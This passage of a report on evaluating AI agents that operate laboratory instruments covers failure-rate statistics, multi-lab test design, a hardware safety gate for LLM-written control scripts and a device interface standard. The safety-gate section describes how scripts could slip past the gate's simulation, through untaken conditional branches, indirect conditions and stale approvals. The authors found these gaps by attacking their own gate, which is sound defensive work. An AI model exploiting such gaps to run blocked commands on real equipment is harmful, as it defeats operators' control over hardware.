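so showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The first unaided run on the tunnelling microscope took 70.8 minutes. At that pace, 300 runs would take 354 hours, or almost 15 days without a break.

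An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing by completing 300 runs without a failure. After one failure, the testers would need about 474 runs in total to show a failure rate below 1%, which would take 559 hours.

The formula also works for events per hour. QuEra's laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour, but with the settings Claude found, it stayed locked for about 19 hours. No events in 19 hours gives an upper limit of 3/19, or 0.16 an hour, so if the failures are independent, the rate fell at least tenfold.

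That condition is easy to violate. QuEra's five unsuccessful recoveries all had the same cause, which was the state of the test rig. If another laboratory's rig stayed in that state all day, far more than 0.7% of that day's recoveries could fail. Three hundred runs on one good day are therefore weaker evidence than 300 runs over several months. The limit also applies only to the kinds of faults and samples tested.

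Ranking two clearly different agents can take much less time than showing that either is safe to leave alone. If one succeeds in 80% of runs and the other in 60%, about 80 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 70.8 minutes a run, that takes about 94 hours of instrument time per agent.

### Separating the model from the laboratory

An agent's score depends on where and when it runs as well as on the model. A simple way to describe this is

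score = average + model + instrument + laboratory + day + (model × instrument) + chance

where each term is the amount that the factor adds or subtracts. The term in brackets covers models that suit one instrument better than another.

To estimate these effects, testers have to run every model on every instrument, on several days and in random order. If one model runs only on Monday and another only on Tuesday, a difference in their results could come from the model or the day. If each laboratory has only one instrument, testers can't separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the instrument, so they need at least two instruments in each laboratory or instruments they can move between laboratories.

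Adding laboratories can improve the estimate of an agent's success rate more than adding runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in about 80% of runs on average, and its success rate varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A test of 300 runs in one laboratory estimates its average rate across laboratories with a standard error of about 10 points. Even 3,000 runs there would leave the error at about 10 points, because the extra runs only make the estimate for that laboratory more precise. Dividing the original 300 runs among five laboratories halves the error to about 5 points.

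Model rankings can change with the instrument. If one model succeeds in 80% of runs on one microscope and 60% on another, while a second model succeeds in 70% on both, their averages are equal, but the better choice depends on the microscope.

Most current results each come from a single site. R&D World points out that PNNL tested AutoLabs in one laboratory on one instrument. QuEra went a step further with a second wavelength, at which Claude found new settings in one night and made the laser about ten times quieter, but this result came from the same company as the first.

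One real instrument may therefore be no better than a simulator for estimating an agent's success rate in other laboratories. The instrument has only one history and one set of quirks, and a simulator that varies many conditions might give a better average.

A real instrument can fail in ways that a simulator's developers never thought to include. If an agent at one bench keeps stirring a foaming sample, the developers learn that their simulator needs to model foaming, though they don't yet know how common the problem is. One real instrument is enough to show that a simulator is incomplete, but several are needed to estimate how often agents will fail. Even several may not represent a laboratory with very different equipment.

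### Protecting the equipment during a test

An agent that runs hundreds of faulty experiments will sometimes request something dangerous. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a safety gate for an experiment at Duke University that holds charged atoms in a trap. The agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own control scripts. Each script goes through these steps:

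1. The gate searches the script for forbidden commands, such as ones that start other programs.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the devices, and records every operation.
3. It compares each frequency, voltage and other setting with the operator's limits for that device. A value outside the limits blocks the script, and a device without limits sends it to a person.
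4. If everything passes, the gate issues a token that authorises this exact request once, and the script runs on the real equipment.

People must approve calls to instruments that the simulation doesn't cover. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

The light detector in the simulated run always returns a count of zero, so if a script raises a voltage only after detecting light, the simulation never reaches that command. The gate rejects obvious cases, but a script could express the same condition indirectly. Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical because 20 yes-or-no measurements can produce more than a million paths. The gate also continues to accept previously approved scripts after an operator tightens a limit, until the operator cancels those approvals. Wang and colleagues attacked their own gate with 1,932 test scripts to find the limits of its protection.

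Like the program that checked requests for the diamond sensor, the gate doesn't assess whether an experiment makes sense. Software also can't guarantee that the physical set-up matches its records, so on the flow-chemistry platform in *La Agente Óptima*, a technician has to confirm that the vials are in the right places before the chemistry starts.

The gate should log every request it blocks, and testers should count those requests against the agent. Otherwise an agent that often asks for dangerous voltages would look as safe as one that never does. The limits must also leave the agent enough freedom to fix the planted faults, unlike the disabled voltage control at Boston College.

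### A common interface and places to run the tests

Laboratories are easier to compare if agents can use the same commands in all of them. The Model Hardware Standard could provide those commands. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the standard was released as a research preview on 27 August 2026. Anthropic describes a driver for each device with simple commands such as "read" and "write". The device's owner adds information in plain language, such as the weight of a robot arm, and the driver then produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what it can change and which safety limits apply. Anthropic says any model can use the standard.

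Testers could also plant some silent faults in such a driver, for example by adding 1 to every reading. This would be cheap, repeatable and safe for the instrument. It would not reproduce a fault that changes the sample itself, such as a leaking pipette.

The evidence on safety is still thin. noze reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six problems, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and that the system blocked all six before any device moved. If the six were a random sample of possible problems, the result would still be compatible with the system missing up to 39% of them. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials.)

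As of late August, the full specification was not public, and there were no standard tests to show that a driver follows it. Older standards for connecting equipment, such as SiLA 2 and OPC UA, don't focus on describing devices to language models. The new standard works only with instruments that have a programming interface. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners and to publish findings when it makes the standard open source. Because Anthropic sells one of the models that these evaluations would test, an independent group should choose the faults and score the runs.

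Shared laboratories could host the tests. PNNL is a plausible candidate because it plans to do autonomous research across the whole institution (PNNL, 2026). It is also building digital twins of robotic systems, which researchers use to prepare experiments before moving to the real equipment. Testers could match simulated and physical runs by giving the same agents the same fault first in the digital twin and then on the robot.

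Commercial cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, can already do large numbers of runs, as Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 showed. But their aims conflict with a testbed's. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes a fully autonomous laboratory as one that does its own calibration, cleaning and predictive maintenance. Customers want this automation, but it removes many of the faults that an agent should learn to handle. A cloud laboratory hosting a testbed would have to set aside equipment that testers may miscalibrate, jam and contaminate without affecting anyone else's samples.

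The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) considers two models for widening access to self-driving laboratories, a central facility and a network, and the choice would also affect testing. A central facility could maintain expensive equipment and keep its faults secret, but its results would describe only one laboratory. A network could measure variation between sites. If five laboratories shared the 300 runs from the earlier calculation, each would do 60, which would take about three days of continuous work.
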